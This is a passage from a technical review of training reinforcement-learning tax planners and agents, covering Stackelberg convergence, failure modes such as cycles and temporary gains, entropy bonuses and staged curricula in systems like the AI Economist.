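$$Q^2_{k+1}(s,a,b) = r^2(s,a,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a,b)\, \max_{b'} Q^2_k\big(s', a_k(s'), b'\big)$$

The leader's update depends on the follower's current response b_k, and the follower's update depends on the leader's current choice a_k. A tiny change in the follower's values can switch its response, and that switch can greatly change the leader's value, so errors may not shrink from one round to the next. Jeong and Lee state that the updates can converge under suitable conditions, but that without those conditions they can enter a limit cycle, in which the policies repeat periodically without settling at a Stackelberg equilibrium.

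Their own condition limits how much each side depends on the other. At the current choices, a switch by the other player to any different action may lower a player's value by at most ε. With rewards between −1 and 1, the error after k rounds then satisfies

$$\lVert Q^1_k - Q^1_* \rVert_\infty \le \frac{6\gamma^k}{1-\gamma} + \frac{3\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The first term shrinks to zero with training but the second remains, so the theorem only keeps the values within a band around the solution, and a small cycle could continue inside that band. The band can also be too wide to be useful. No two sets of values can differ by more than 2/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only if ε is below ⅔. The general argument guarantees only that the condition holds for some ε up to 2/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.8.

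In Jeong and Lee's experiment, the error shrank steadily from five random starts. The game had only one state, so the best action depended only on immediate rewards. Both players' choices were fixed after the first update, so no cycle could have appeared. The experiment is consistent with the bound but gives no evidence about how often larger games cycle. The constructed games from 2005 remain the firmer evidence that cycles occur.

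### Gradient methods that stop in the wrong place

Gradient methods can also diverge, cycle or converge to false solutions. Zenati, Muir and Youcef-Toumi (2026), who propose a new algorithm for finding Stackelberg equilibria, list three causes. The two objectives may have very different curvature, so a step size that suits one learner is wrong for the other. The follower's best response may change abruptly after a small move by the leader. And an update can leave the follower no longer playing its best response to the leader, even if it was doing so before.

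They tested nine methods on a small problem in which the leader chooses x and the follower chooses y, and each minimises a cost:

$$f = (x-1)^2 + 0.6xy + 0.15y^2, \qquad g = \big(y - 0.8x + 0.2x^3\big)^2 + 0.1y^4$$

From 500 random starting points, three methods that leave the follower's response out of the leader's gradient never reached the equilibrium. Two established methods that include the response reached it every time, as did the new algorithm.

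The three failed methods all settled at the same remaining error, 0.213, rather than cycling, so their training curves would have ended flat. The cost functions explain why. At about x = 0.84 and y = 0.53, the follower is at its best response and the leader's gradient is zero if it treats y as fixed. The response term that the leader leaves out equals 0.213 there. The methods had solved the simultaneous-move game, at a cost to the leader of 0.332, when committing to x = 0.73 would have lowered the cost to 0.320. One of the three computed the follower's best response between leader updates, but this did not help because the leader's gradient still left out the response term. *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025) gives a similar counterexample for step-by-step planning, which can stop changing at a policy that is not a Stackelberg equilibrium.

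### Temporary gains

The planner's reward can also rise because the agents have not yet adapted to its latest change. This is why revenue jumped after the tax on the one worker doubled.

For large simulations, this pattern is inferred from reasonable indirect evidence, because the published curves for the AI Economist and for Curry and colleagues' economies do not isolate it. Curry and colleagues retrained each group alone at two points and found large gains in the middle of training but much smaller ones at the end. Some mid-training rewards therefore depended on behaviour that the other learners would have abandoned with more practice. Curry and colleagues also kept the policies random at first so that a newly activated firm or government would not exploit the others too quickly. This evidence does not show that the planner's reward was too high before training finished, because agents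 that have not yet learned to earn efficiently can just as well make it too low.

In The AI Economist, the planner raised the rates on the first, third and fourth income brackets between 250 million and 1 billion training samples. Incomes before tax hardly changed, while incomes after tax became more equal. If the gain had come from agents that had not yet adapted to the new rates, incomes before tax should have fallen as they adapted. But two snapshots cannot rule out a rise and fall in between. Saving the planner's network at the peak of its reward curve risks choosing a tax policy whose advantage will disappear once the agents adapt.

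### Falls that do no harm

Reward can fall during successful training. In Curry and colleagues' open economy, consumers trained first, before firms began learning to set prices and wages. Once the firms began to learn, they quickly raised prices and lowered wages, which increased their profits and reduced the consumers' reward. The consumers' earlier reward had been high only because nobody was setting prices for profit, so its fall did not indicate a training failure. All three runs reached similar outcomes, and retraining one group alone brought little gain.

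One component of the planner's objective can fall while the objective itself rises. In the 2020 experiments, the AI Economist's taxes produced 47 per cent more equality and 11 per cent less productivity than an untaxed economy, so equality multiplied by productivity was about 31 per cent higher. The agents had first trained without taxes, so productivity had to fall during later training to reach this result.

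Curricula can also make reward fall. If a schedule raises the penalty for labour during training, an agent that works the same amount receives less reward. Curry and colleagues mark on their plots when the firms and the government start to learn, which makes drops caused by the curriculum easier to interpret. Marking every change in the labour penalty or tax limits would help in the same way.

### Which other curves to plot

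Reward alone is not enough to distinguish these cases, but it can be plotted alongside the tax rates, the agents' labour, the entropy of each policy (how random its choices are) and the error of each value function. The table shows how each mechanism should affect these curves.

| Pattern | Reward | Tax rates | Labour | Policy entropy | Value-function error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
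| Collapse | Agents' flat near zero, planner's very low | Little effect on anything | Falls to almost nothing | Agents' falls early, planner's can stay high | Falls, because nothing happens |
| Cycle | Rises and falls repeatedly | Repeat with the same period | Repeats, ahead of or behind the taxes | May repeat | Rises after each swing |
| Temporary gain | Planner's peaks, then falls | Change before the peak | Keeps adjusting after the taxes stop | Often little change | Agents' jumps, then shrinks |
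| Harmless fall | One side's drops, then levels off | Move to a new level and stay | Moves to a new level and stays | Settles | Jumps once, then shrinks |

The order of events matters most when the planner's gains are temporary. If its reward falls while tax rates are steady and labour is still changing, the agents are probably still adapting to those rates. If tax rates keep rising as labour falls, the planner may be heading for the collapse in the one-worker example.

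The planner's entropy should be averaged only over steps where it has a real choice. In the AI Economist, the planner chooses among 22 settings for each bracket at the first of every 100 steps, and has a single permitted action at the other 99. Its entropy per bracket can be at most ln 22, or about 3.09, when it has a choice, but the average over all steps would be at most about 0.03, even for a completely random planner. Planner entropy that rises late in training is a warning sign that the agents may have stopped earning, because taxes then no longer affect the planner's reward and only its entropy bonus is left to optimise.

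A small value-function error does not prove that training has succeeded, because the returns of idle agents are easy to predict. The error is more useful for identifying when a disturbance occurred. A jump in the agents' error just after a tax change suggests that their predictions are out of date, while a jump in the planner's error alone suggests that the agents have changed their behaviour.

All these curves should be plotted separately for each learner, or at least for each skill level, even when the agents share a network. An average can stay level while one agent stops working and another takes over its trade. In the AI Economist, a higher tax on incomes between 204 and 510 coins lowered the earnings of the two least skilled agents, even though they never earned that much. The most skilled agent bought fewer materials from them, and prices fell. A plot of average income against the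 average tax rate would not show the cause.

Runs need separate curves as well. If two runs cycle half a period apart, their average is a straight line.

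## Must the agents finish adapting before the planner updates?

With full nesting, the planner waits for its agents to converge, so its reward reflects how they behave once they have adjusted to the rules, which is the information it needs. Nesting also keeps the environment stationary for every learner, because the two sides never update in the same loop. Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) make this point in *The Good Shepherd*, where they trained planners with nested loops.

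The main argument against waiting for the agents to finish adapting is that it takes a lot of training, much of which may be unnecessary. In the one-worker example, the planner lost less than 2 per cent of the best possible revenue when the worker had made only 80 per cent of its full response. With several agents, adaptation may also never finish, because agents with conflicting interests can cycle even under fixed rules.

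### What the planner's reward has to measure

In *Oracles & Followers*, Gerstgrasser and Parkes separate the planner's problem from how the agents learn. They replace the agents' training with an oracle, which is any procedure that takes the planner's policy and returns the agents' best response. The oracle could be reinforcement learning, an optimiser or a network trained in advance.

With several agents, the oracle returns an equilibrium among them under the planner's rules. The same rules may allow more than one equilibrium, and the choice of oracle determines which one the planner faces. Two research groups that train their agents differently could therefore arrive at different taxes, each optimal given how that group's agents behave.

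Their Lemma 1 gives two conditions:

- For every policy the planner might choose, the agents reach a best response to it.
- The planner's value for that policy is the reward it earns against that best response, and nothing else.

If both hold, the planner's best policy and the agents' response to it form a Stackelberg equilibrium, because the conditions make the planner's training problem identical to the definition of the equilibrium. Gerstgrasser and Parkes also prove a rough converse, that a training problem whose solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium in every game must compute the agents' best response. Its rewards may differ from the original ones as long as the same policy comes out best. The lemma applies only once the planner has found its best policy, so it doesn't guarantee that a learning algorithm will find one.

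This guarantee does not cover the AI Economist because its agents do not train to convergence under each tax policy. Gerstgrasser and Parkes add that its planner seems to collect reward while the agents are still learning.

The Good Shepherd uses nested loops, but it is still excluded for the second of these reasons. For each planner update, the algorithm creates new agents at random and lets them take 50 learning steps against a fixed planner. It then changes the planner's policy to increase the planner's total reward over those 50 steps. This favours rules that agents learn quickly. Suppose one rule earns the planner 1 per step once the agents have learned it, which takes 5 steps, and another earns 2 per step but takes 30 steps to learn. If the planner earns nothing before then, the totals are 45 and 40, so the algorithm picks the first rule, although it earns half as much per step in the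 long run. With 100 learning steps, the totals would be 95 and 140, and the algorithm would pick the second rule.

Gerstgrasser and Parkes produced this error in a very small game in which a planner and an agent each choose one of two restaurants. The planner earns 2 if they meet at its favourite, 1 if they meet at the agent's favourite, and 0 if they miss each other. The experimenters made the planner's favourite worth very little to the agent, so the agent was slow to learn to go there. A planner that collected reward while the agent was still learning no longer found the better restaurant reliably. When missing each other also carried a penalty, it could consistently learn to choose the worse one.

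The planner's reward while the agents are learning can still be a sensible objective. Balaguer and colleagues wanted planners that would work with people, and they tested one on 236 groups who played ten rounds of an investment game. People are learning for much of such a short game, so the planner's results during that time matter. A government might likewise care about the years in which people adjust to a new tax.

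A result that falls outside the guarantee can still be correct. On the 12 small games that both papers use, the Good Shepherd's planners came very close to the theoretical optimum. The Gather-Trade-Build results can't be checked this way, because Zheng and colleagues had no way to compute the game's equilibrium.

### Threats that the planner never carries out

Gerstgrasser and Parkes prove in their Theorem 2 that a planner using reinforcement learning can fail even when the oracle is perfect and the agents best-respond the moment the planner's policy changes. In this setting, both conditions of the lemma hold, and the planner receives no misleading rewards from half-trained agents.

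Their example is a variant of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. The planner's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planner cooperates | 0, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Planner defects | −1, −3 | −3, −2 |

In any single round the agent does better to defect, while the planner does better to cooperate. The planner wants the agent to cooperate too. Each player remembers only the other's last move, so apart from its opening move the planner's policy consists of one reply to cooperation and one reply to defection. This leaves four policies:

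| Reply to cooperation | Reply to defection | Agent's best response | Planner's reward per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | Always defect | −2 |
| Cooperate | Defect | Always cooperate | 0 |
| Defect | Cooperate | Always defect | −2 |
| Defect | Defect | Always defect | −3 |

The planner's best policy is tit-for-tat, which copies the agent's last move. It works because the agent would lose by defecting. But an agent facing tit-for-tat never defects, so the planner never retaliates and collects no data on the value of retaliation.

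All the planner's experience of replying to a defection comes from the other three policies, where it earned −2 in rounds when it cooperated and −3 in rounds when it defected. Q-learning therefore assigns a higher value to cooperating after a defection, and the planner learns to do so. The agent then defects in every round, and the planner earns −2 per round when it could have earned 0.

More exploration does not fix this. The agent responds to the planner's policy as a whole, so a single experimental retaliation loses the planner a point without changing what the agent does next. Policy gradients have the same fault, because the return after a retaliation is lower than the return after forgiveness. The proof for Q-learning holds for any learning rate and discount factor. In an experiment on this game, the planner failed across the learning rates and algorithms that Gerstgrasser and Parkes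 tried. An evolutionary method, which compares the total rewards of whole policies, succeeded.

The AI Economist's planner is partly protected against this failure. It must set a rate even for brackets that no agent will reach, so each rate is an action followed by a reward. The problem could still arise with threats that span periods. For example, the planner might threaten to raise next year's rates if agents delay income. If the threat works, no agent delays income, and the planner gets no experience of carrying it out.

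### Training the agents inside the planner's episode

Theorem 1 of *Oracles & Followers* provides a remedy. It requires an oracle that learns about the planner's policy only through queries, in which it presents an observation and records the planner's action. Agents that learn by reinforcement learning meet this requirement because they receive only actions from the planner, but an optimiser that reads the planner's network weights would not meet it.

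The planner's episode then has two segments. In the first, every step is one of the oracle's queries, and the planner earns no reward. The second begins once the oracle finds the agents' best response, and is an ordinary episode against agents that play that response. For the planner, the two segments together form a decision process with a single learner and some hidden information. The next state depends only on the current state and the planner's action, so ordinary reinforcement learning applies, with its usual convergence conditions.

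In the prisoner's dilemma, one of the queries the planner answers is what it would do after a defection. If it answers "defect" and otherwise cooperates, the agent cooperates and the planner earns 0 over the next ten rounds. If it answers "cooperate", the agent defects and the planner earns −20. A policy gradient credits each action with all the reward that follows it, so the planner learns that answering "defect" earns it 20 points more than answering "cooperate".

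When the agents learn by reinforcement learning, the initial segment is their entire training run. This schedule is the same as the nested one, except that the planner's actions during the agents' training now count as part of its own experience. Gerstgrasser and Parkes acknowledge that episodes become very long and that the planner earns reward only at the end of them.

The planner must also act the same way during the queries as in the real game. In one experiment, the planner received an extra input that was 0 during the queries and 1 during the real game. It learned to answer the queries with tit-for-tat, which led the agent to cooperate, and then defected throughout the real game. Its reward was much higher, but the outcome was not a Stackelberg equilibrium, because the agent was responding to a policy that the planner did not follow. A step counter in the planner's observations can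 have the same effect.

One way to shorten the inner loop is to keep the agents' policies from one planner update to the next, on the assumption that a small change in the rules requires only a small change in behaviour. In the restaurant game experiment, this could leave both players at the agent's favourite, worth 1 to the planner, instead of the Stackelberg equilibrium, worth 2. When the planner tries its own favourite, it earns 0 because the agent still goes to the other restaurant, so the planner goes back. An agent that started from scratch would learn to follow the planner. The AI Economist also keeps its agents' networks throughout training, so its planner could in principle get stuck in the same way.

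### Letting the planner learn slowly

Time-scale separation replaces waiting with a difference in speed. The planner and agents update in the same iterations, but the planner changes its rules so slowly that the agents stay close to their best response. Write α_k for the agents' step size in iteration k and β_k for the planner's. The standard conditions are

$$\sum_k \alpha_k = \sum_k \beta_k = \infty, \qquad \sum_k \big(\alpha_k^2 + \beta_k^2\big) < \infty, \qquad \lim_{k \to \infty} \frac{\beta_k}{\alpha_k} = 0$$

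The infinite sums ensure that the steps don't shrink so fast that either side stalls before reaching its target. The finite sum ensures that they shrink fast enough for random noise to average out. The limit makes the planner ever slower relative to the agents. For example, with α_k = k^−0.6 and β_k = k^−0.9, the planner's steps are about an eighth the size of the agents' after 1,000 iterations and about a sixty-third after a million. In the AI Economist, the agents learn faster than the planner by a fixed factor, so theorems that require this limit don't apply to it.

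Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, use these conditions for a planner that charges each agent for the harm it does to others. If agent i chooses x_i at a private cost ℓ_i, and Φ is the cost to society, the charge per unit of x_i moves towards the agent's externality:

$$p_{i,k+1} = (1-\beta_k)\,p_{i,k} + \beta_k\left(\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

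This planner does not follow the gradient of its own objective, so it does not need the response term that a slow planner would otherwise lack. It can also make progress where that gradient is zero, as a routing example from the same paper shows. Two roads connect the same two places, and the travel time on each equals its share of the traffic. With no toll on one road and a toll of 1.5 on the other, everyone takes the free road, and total travel time is 1. An even split would reduce it to 0.5. A small change in either toll moves nobody, so the gradient is zero and a gradient-based planner does not change the tolls, even if it fully accounts for the drivers' response. This planner instead moves each toll towards the externality on that road, which is initially 1 on the crowded road and 0 on the empty one. Once the tolls are close enough together, traffic spreads out, and both tolls settle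 at 0.5.

Maheshwari and colleagues prove that any point at which both sides stop changing is socially optimal. Their convergence proof needs stronger assumptions:

- For every set of charges, the agents have exactly one Nash equilibrium, and it shifts gradually as the charges change.
- With the charges held fixed, the agents' learning reaches that equilibrium from any starting point.
- The social cost is strictly convex, so it has a single lowest point.
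- The charges would settle if the agents were always at equilibrium, and no variable grows without limit.

They show that the process converges from any starting point in a class of games with quadratic costs, given some further conditions on how the agents affect one another. For traffic on general road networks, they prove convergence only from starting points near the optimum.

Several of these assumptions fail for tax design. Maheshwari and colleagues assume that the social cost depends on what the agents do but not directly on the charges, and they leave the other case to future work. Tax revenue depends directly on the tax rate, and so does equality in the AI Economist, because the simulation measures it after redistribution. They also assume a single equilibrium, which a simulated economy may not have. The economies that Curry and colleagues trained without exports could settle at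 outcomes with very different welfare.

Newer theory still requires a single stable equilibrium. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers the kind of data reinforcement learning produces, where each sample depends on the one before. Its main new step shows that the fast variables can never grow much beyond the largest value the slow ones have reached, which helps rule out runaway growth in either set. The theorem still assumes that each time scale has one equilibrium, reached from every starting point.

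### How many agent updates are enough?

Another group of proofs, mostly from 2025 and 2026, concerns bilevel reinforcement learning, which is another name for nested reinforcement learning. Many rely on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. For an agent with weights θ and a loss f (its return with the sign reversed), the condition is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \nabla f(\theta) \rVert^2 \;\ge\; \mu\,\big(f(\theta) - f^*\big)$$

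where f* is the lowest possible loss and μ is a positive constant. The gradient can be close to zero only if the agent is close to its best possible return, so the agent cannot get stuck anywhere else. The worker in the tax example meets the condition exactly, with μ = 1. An agent in the AI Economist that has learned to stand still does not. Its gradient is almost zero although it could earn far more by working, so the condition either fails or holds only with a μ too small to be useful. In effect, the condition assumes that the agents never collapse.

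Gaur, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first bound on how much data such training needs. The number of samples grows as ε⁻³, apart from logarithmic factors, where ε is the error allowed. Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, reduced this to ε⁻². Under the newer bound, making ε ten times smaller takes about 100 times as many samples, rather than about 1,000 times as many.

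In their result, the number of agent updates needed per planner update grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. Under the PL condition, each agent update removes a fixed share of the remaining error, so each tenfold gain in accuracy takes the same number of extra updates. The agents need to adapt only until the error in their response is smaller than the other errors in the planner's gradient, so they don't have to finish adapting before the planner updates.

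Saxena and colleagues allow the agent to have several optimal policies, but the one it follows must have no other optimal policy close to it and must change smoothly with the rules. Otherwise, they explain, the agent's response may jump, and the planner's objective has no meaningful gradient at that point. In the small payoff table that introduced Stackelberg equilibrium, the response jumps at p = ½, which is where the planner's best policy lies.

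Other methods have no inner loop. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates both levels together and adds an entropy bonus to the agent's objective. The bonus creates a form of the PL condition and fades during training so that the planner ends up solving the original problem. *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the step sizes in a fixed ratio, so the planner does not need to become ever slower than the agent, but the agent's objective permanently includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The agent's response is guaranteed to be optimal for that penalised objective only under a further PL condition.

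Wei and colleagues also update the incentives and the followers' policies in the same iteration. A constraint pushes each follower's return towards the best it could get under the current incentives. But the followers' policy update also includes the leader's gradient, so the algorithm breaks ties in the leader's favour. The method computes the outcome of a game in which the designer knows every follower's problem, and does not simulate how self-interested agents learn.

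All these proofs show convergence to a stationary point, where the planner's gradient is zero or nearly zero, but the policy there may not be the planner's best. They also treat the agents' side as a single maximisation. This suits the independent followers that Wei and colleagues study, but agents that trade and compete have no single function to maximise. Zeng and colleagues' proof does include interaction, but it depends on gradient alignment. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) notes that most analyses also do not cover agents under constraints, such as a cap on risk. None of these results covers an economy like Gather-Trade-Build, so evidence that a fast inner loop is good enough there has to come from experiments.

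### Agents that have adapted in advance

Nesting the agents' learning inside each planner update can take a lot of computation. In the version of the Good Shepherd that treats the game as a black box, the planner made 10,000 updates. Each update compared 256 slightly altered copies of the planner, each copy faced new agents for 50 learning steps, and each learning step required a ten-round game. Training therefore took 1.28 billion rounds, for games with two players and two actions.

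Gerstgrasser and Parkes avoid the inner loop by training the agent before the planner. The agent's policy takes a description of the planner's policy as an extra input. In the two-action games, this description is the planner's answers to five queries, one for the opening round and one for each combination of moves in the previous round. During pretraining, the agent meets a new random planner in every episode and learns to respond to the planner described. Its network then stays fixed while the planner trains. Each of the planner's episodes begins with the five queries, so the planner can still learn the value of a threat.

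On the 12 iterated matrix games, this method converged in about 50,000 steps, including pretraining, and largely matched the Good Shepherd's rewards. Comparing that with the Good Shepherd's 1.28 billion steps exaggerates the reduction, because Balaguer and colleagues published results only for the end of training, and their planners may have converged much earlier. A fairer comparison is with a method by Brero and colleagues that trains a Q-learning agent inside each of the planner's episodes, because Gerstgrasser and Parkes ran that one themselves. It needed at least 500,000 steps where it converged, and in most of the harder games it was still well short of the optimum after 2 million. The reduction in steps on these games is therefore at least tenfold.

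The method also worked in a modified version of Space Invaders, where one player receives bullets and can sell them to a partner who earns ten times as much per hit. The planner learned the best available price whether it was selling or buying. Although the game's images are complex, the only part of the planner's policy that the agent needed to know was a price.

A tax policy is much harder to describe. Five queries with two possible answers each allow only 32 planner policies, so random pretraining can cover them all. A single tax schedule in the AI Economist has seven rates with 21 possible values each, which gives about 1.8 billion schedules, and the planner's policy can choose a different one for every state of the economy. The agents observe the current tax rates, but they cannot tell from these how the planner would react if they changed their behaviour. Gerstgrasser and Parkes nevertheless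 describe the AI Economist's staged training as a rudimentary form of their own method.

Pretraining also shifts the risk to inaccuracies in the agent's policy. If the agent responds too weakly to some rules, the planner has an incentive to choose those rules, as when the worker with half the proper response led the planner to set a tax of 75 per cent. Gerstgrasser and Parkes checked for this by freezing each finished planner and training the agent further against it. The agent gained nothing, except in the experiments designed to fail. In a larger economy, random pretraining covers a smaller share of the rules the planner might choose, so this check matters more.

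## How do staged training and entropy bonuses steady the process?

The AI Economist trains its agents and planner without waiting for the agents to converge under each tax policy. To make this workable, it introduces labour costs and taxes gradually through a curriculum. It also uses an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that rewards a policy for keeping its action choices random, to keep the planner from settling on a tax policy while the agents learn to respond. Zheng and colleagues (2021) used both methods because they expected training to be unstable whenever agents were far from their best response, and they wanted the agents to adapt to many different taxes before the planner began to optimise.

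Their 2021 settings produce this sequence:

| Stage | Steps | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phase one | 25 or 50 million | No taxes; labour cost rises to its full value |
| Phase two, opening | First 27 million | The maximum tax rate rises from 10 to 100 per cent while the planner chooses almost at random |
| Phase two, transition | Up to 50 million | The planner may set any rate, and its entropy bonus shrinks |
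| Phase two, remainder | Up to 1 billion | The schedules have ended, and everyone keeps learning |

The schedules take up only the first 5 per cent of phase two. After that, stability depends on the learning rates, the number of updates and whatever entropy bonus remains.

### Learning to work before taxes begin

In phase one the agents start from scratch in an economy without taxes, where the utility penalty for labour is small at first. This is meant to stop them from giving up work before they learn how to earn. Under the full penalty, an agent that walked for a whole episode needed about 740 coins to offset it. At a tenth of the penalty it would need about 37, which is the income from four houses at the lowest building skill. A tenfold cut in the penalty reduces the coins needed twentyfold because the first coins an agent earns add the most utility.

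An agent that occasionally builds a house can therefore end up better off, and the policy gradient then makes building more likely. By the time the labour penalty reaches its full size, the agents should have learned how to earn. The table of settings in the 2021 paper doesn't give this schedule's starting value or length, so anyone repeating the experiment from that table has to choose both.

The same table gives 25 million steps for phase one, but the text gives 50 million. The table is probably right, and the figure in the text may be left over from the 2020 version. In that version, Zheng and colleagues ran 60 copies of the economy and collected 12,000 steps per iteration, so a phase of 50 million steps took about 4,170 iterations. In the 2021 version, they ran 30 copies and collected 6,000 steps per iteration, so 25 million steps took the same number of iterations. They also halved the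 schedule for the maximum tax rate, from 54 million steps to 27 million, which is 4,500 iterations in both versions.

### Low taxes, then random ones

When phase two begins, the planner can set the rate in each bracket to 0, 5 or 10 per cent, or leave it unchanged. The simulation enforces the 10 per cent maximum by giving every higher rate a probability of zero. If the maximum rises evenly, as it did in 2020, one more rate becomes available every 1.5 million steps.

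The earlier house example shows why raising the tax cap gradually helps. For an agent with 100 coins and materials close by, building the house is worthwhile at tax rates up to about 36 per cent. Random rates average half the cap, so they stay below 36 per cent on average for the first 18 million steps. Without the cap, they would average 50 per cent from the start.

The planner's entropy bonus keeps its choices random during this period, so the agents get practice with many rates. In the one-worker example, this practice would bring the strength of response, k, close to 1.

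However, the agents get the least practice with the highest taxes. Rates near 100 per cent become available only after about 27 million steps, and in the training curves that Zheng and colleagues published in 2022, the planner started to improve at about 30 million. If a step means one time step in one copy of the economy, the 3 million steps in between contain 30,000 tax periods, in which a random planner would choose each rate about 1,400 times per bracket. The agents keep learning afterwards, but if they react too weakly to high taxes at first, the planner will overestimate how good those taxes are.

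The curves also show that the recipe reduces instability without removing it. Welfare falls while random taxes are introduced, rises once the planner starts to optimise, and still oscillates substantially early in training.

### Why the planner learns more slowly

The agents' and planner's learning settings changed between the first two versions:

| Setting | 2020 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents' learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
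| Planner's learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Agent updates per iteration | 16 | 40 |
| Planner updates per iteration | 4 | 4 |
| Agents' entropy coefficient | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Planner's entropy coefficient | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| Length of phase two | 400 million steps | 1 billion steps |

The learning rate controls how far one update moves a network's weights. Multiplying it by the number of updates per iteration gives a rough measure of how far the weights can move in that iteration. In 2021 this measure was 0.012 for the agents and 0.0004 for the planner, a ratio of 30 to 1. In 2020 the ratio was 12 to 1. The difference in how much their behaviour changes is probably smaller, because PPO limits how much a policy can gain from moving further on the same batch of data.

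When the planner changes its policy slowly, the agents have time to adjust to each small change. But, as in the one-worker example, slow updates alone don't let the planner predict how the agents will respond.

The planner also has much less data to learn from than the agents. In the four-agent economy, each iteration yields 24,000 agent decisions but only 60 tax schedules, because each of the 30 copies of the economy passes through two tax periods. Updating the planner many more times on those 60 schedules could fit it to chance events.

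The agents make 40 updates because the algorithm divides their 24,000 decisions into batches of 600. The text of the 2021 paper gives a batch size of 400, which would produce 60 updates, but its table gives 600, which matches the reported 40.

### How an entropy bonus changes learning

A policy's entropy is zero when it always takes the same action and highest when every action is equally likely. Curry and colleagues write the objective with an entropy bonus as

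$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[A_t] + \alpha H(\pi_\theta), \qquad H(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(a \mid o)\big]$$

A_t is the advantage, as in PPO, and the coefficient α sets the strength of the bonus. For a single decision in which action a has value Q(a), the best policy under this objective is

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(a')/\alpha}}$$

With the entropy bonus, the best policy gives every action some probability, with better actions more likely, instead of always taking the action with the highest value.

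This delays the planner's commitment to one policy. Suppose the planner estimates that one of two tax rates is better by 0.1, a difference that may only reflect how badly the agents currently behave. It would choose the better-looking rate 55 per cent of the time with α = 0.5, 69 per cent with α = 0.125 and 98 per cent with α = 0.025. A strong bonus therefore keeps the planner trying both rates while its estimates are poor. As the bonus shrinks, the planner acts on smaller differences.

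The effect of a given α depends on the scale of the advantages. Curry and colleagues rescale the advantages to a standard deviation of 1, so their values of α can't be compared directly with those from a system that scales advantages differently.

An entropy bonus for the agents also smooths the planner's problem. In the small payoff table that introduced Stackelberg equilibrium, where the planner plays top with probability p, its payoff drops from almost 3.5 to about 1.5 as p rises past ½ and the agent switches from right to left. The planner's gradient is 1 right up to the drop, so it gives no indication that the planner should stop increasing p.

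If the agent has an entropy bonus, it plays right with probability

$$r = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(1-2p)/\alpha}}$$

The planner's expected payoff is 1 + p + 2r, which now changes gradually. Its gradient reaches zero before the steepest part of the fall, so a learning algorithm can find the maximum:

| Agent's α | Planner's best p | Chance that the agent plays right | Planner's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
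| 0 (ties go to the planner) | 0.50 | 100% | 3.50 |
| 0.025 | 0.44 | 99.4% | 3.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 97.4% | 3.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 85.4% | 2.77 |

The agent's entropy bonus smooths the problem but also changes its solution. With a larger bonus, the planner stays further from the point where the agent switches actions, and it earns less. If the bonus were removed after the planner had trained at α = 0.1, the agent would always play right, but the planner would still earn only 3.32. The planner would have to resume training to approach 3.5.

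### What happens if the bonus stays

The planner's own bonus changes the result as well. In the one-worker example, suppose the worker responds fully to each tax it sees and the tax varies around the optimum of 50 per cent. Average revenue is then

$$\mathbb{E}[t(1-t)] = 0.25 - \mathrm{Var}(t)$$

A planner that picks all rates with equal probability collects 0.167 on average, a third less than the maximum. If its rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, it collects 0.24, so a little leftover randomness reduces the amount collected only slightly in this case.

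The entropy bonus can also shift the average tax rate. When the best rate is zero, every random departure raises the tax, so the average ends up too high. In a bracket that few agents reach, the planner's reward hardly depends on the rate, so the bonus keeps the planner choosing almost evenly among the available rates. A learned rate of around 50 per cent there would be weak evidence that 50 per cent is best. This matters for the AI Economist because, in the four-agent economy that Zheng and colleagues analysed in 2022, its taxes left 92 per cent fewer incomes in the top bracket than the baseline policies did.

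The table of settings in the 2021 paper doesn't show whether 0.125 is the first or last value of the planner's coefficient. But Zheng and colleagues write that they regularised all the policies strongly for the remainder of training, so the final taxes probably still include some of this bias. Choosing each bracket's most probable rate after training would remove the randomness from the taxes, but the agents would already have learned under random taxes.

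The obvious remedy is to remove the bonus gradually, as the Hessian-free algorithm from the previous section does with the agent's bonus. But in 2022, Zheng and colleagues reported that their planner failed to improve when its bonus shrank too quickly, partly because agents that had not yet learned to behave well distorted the planner's reward.

### Consumers, then firms, then a government

Curry and colleagues extended the approach to their economy of 100 consumers, 10 firms and a government. The firms' prices and wages act as rules for the consumers, and the government taxes both groups. If a consumer learns alongside untrained firms and an untrained government, both keep changing its incentives.

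The curriculum introduces them one at a time:

1. The consumers learn while prices, wages and taxes stay fixed. The cost of work starts low and rises slowly.
2. The firms begin to vary prices and wages over a widening range, but their network doesn't learn yet.
3. Once the full range is open, the firms start to learn alongside the consumers.
4. Taxes start at zero, and their range widens while the government's network remains untrained.
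5. When every tax rate is available, the government starts to learn.

At full range, a firm can choose among prices from 0 to 2,500 in steps of 500 and wages from 0 to 44 in steps of 11. The government sets one tax on wages and another on profits, each from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 20. The government's learning rate is 0.0005, half that of the consumers and firms.

Curry and colleagues wanted to give followers time to learn their best response before a leader began to exploit it. They also wanted to keep learners from changing their behaviour too quickly after a large loss, since high prices or taxes can wipe out a consumer's gains even when the consumer's own behaviour hasn't changed.

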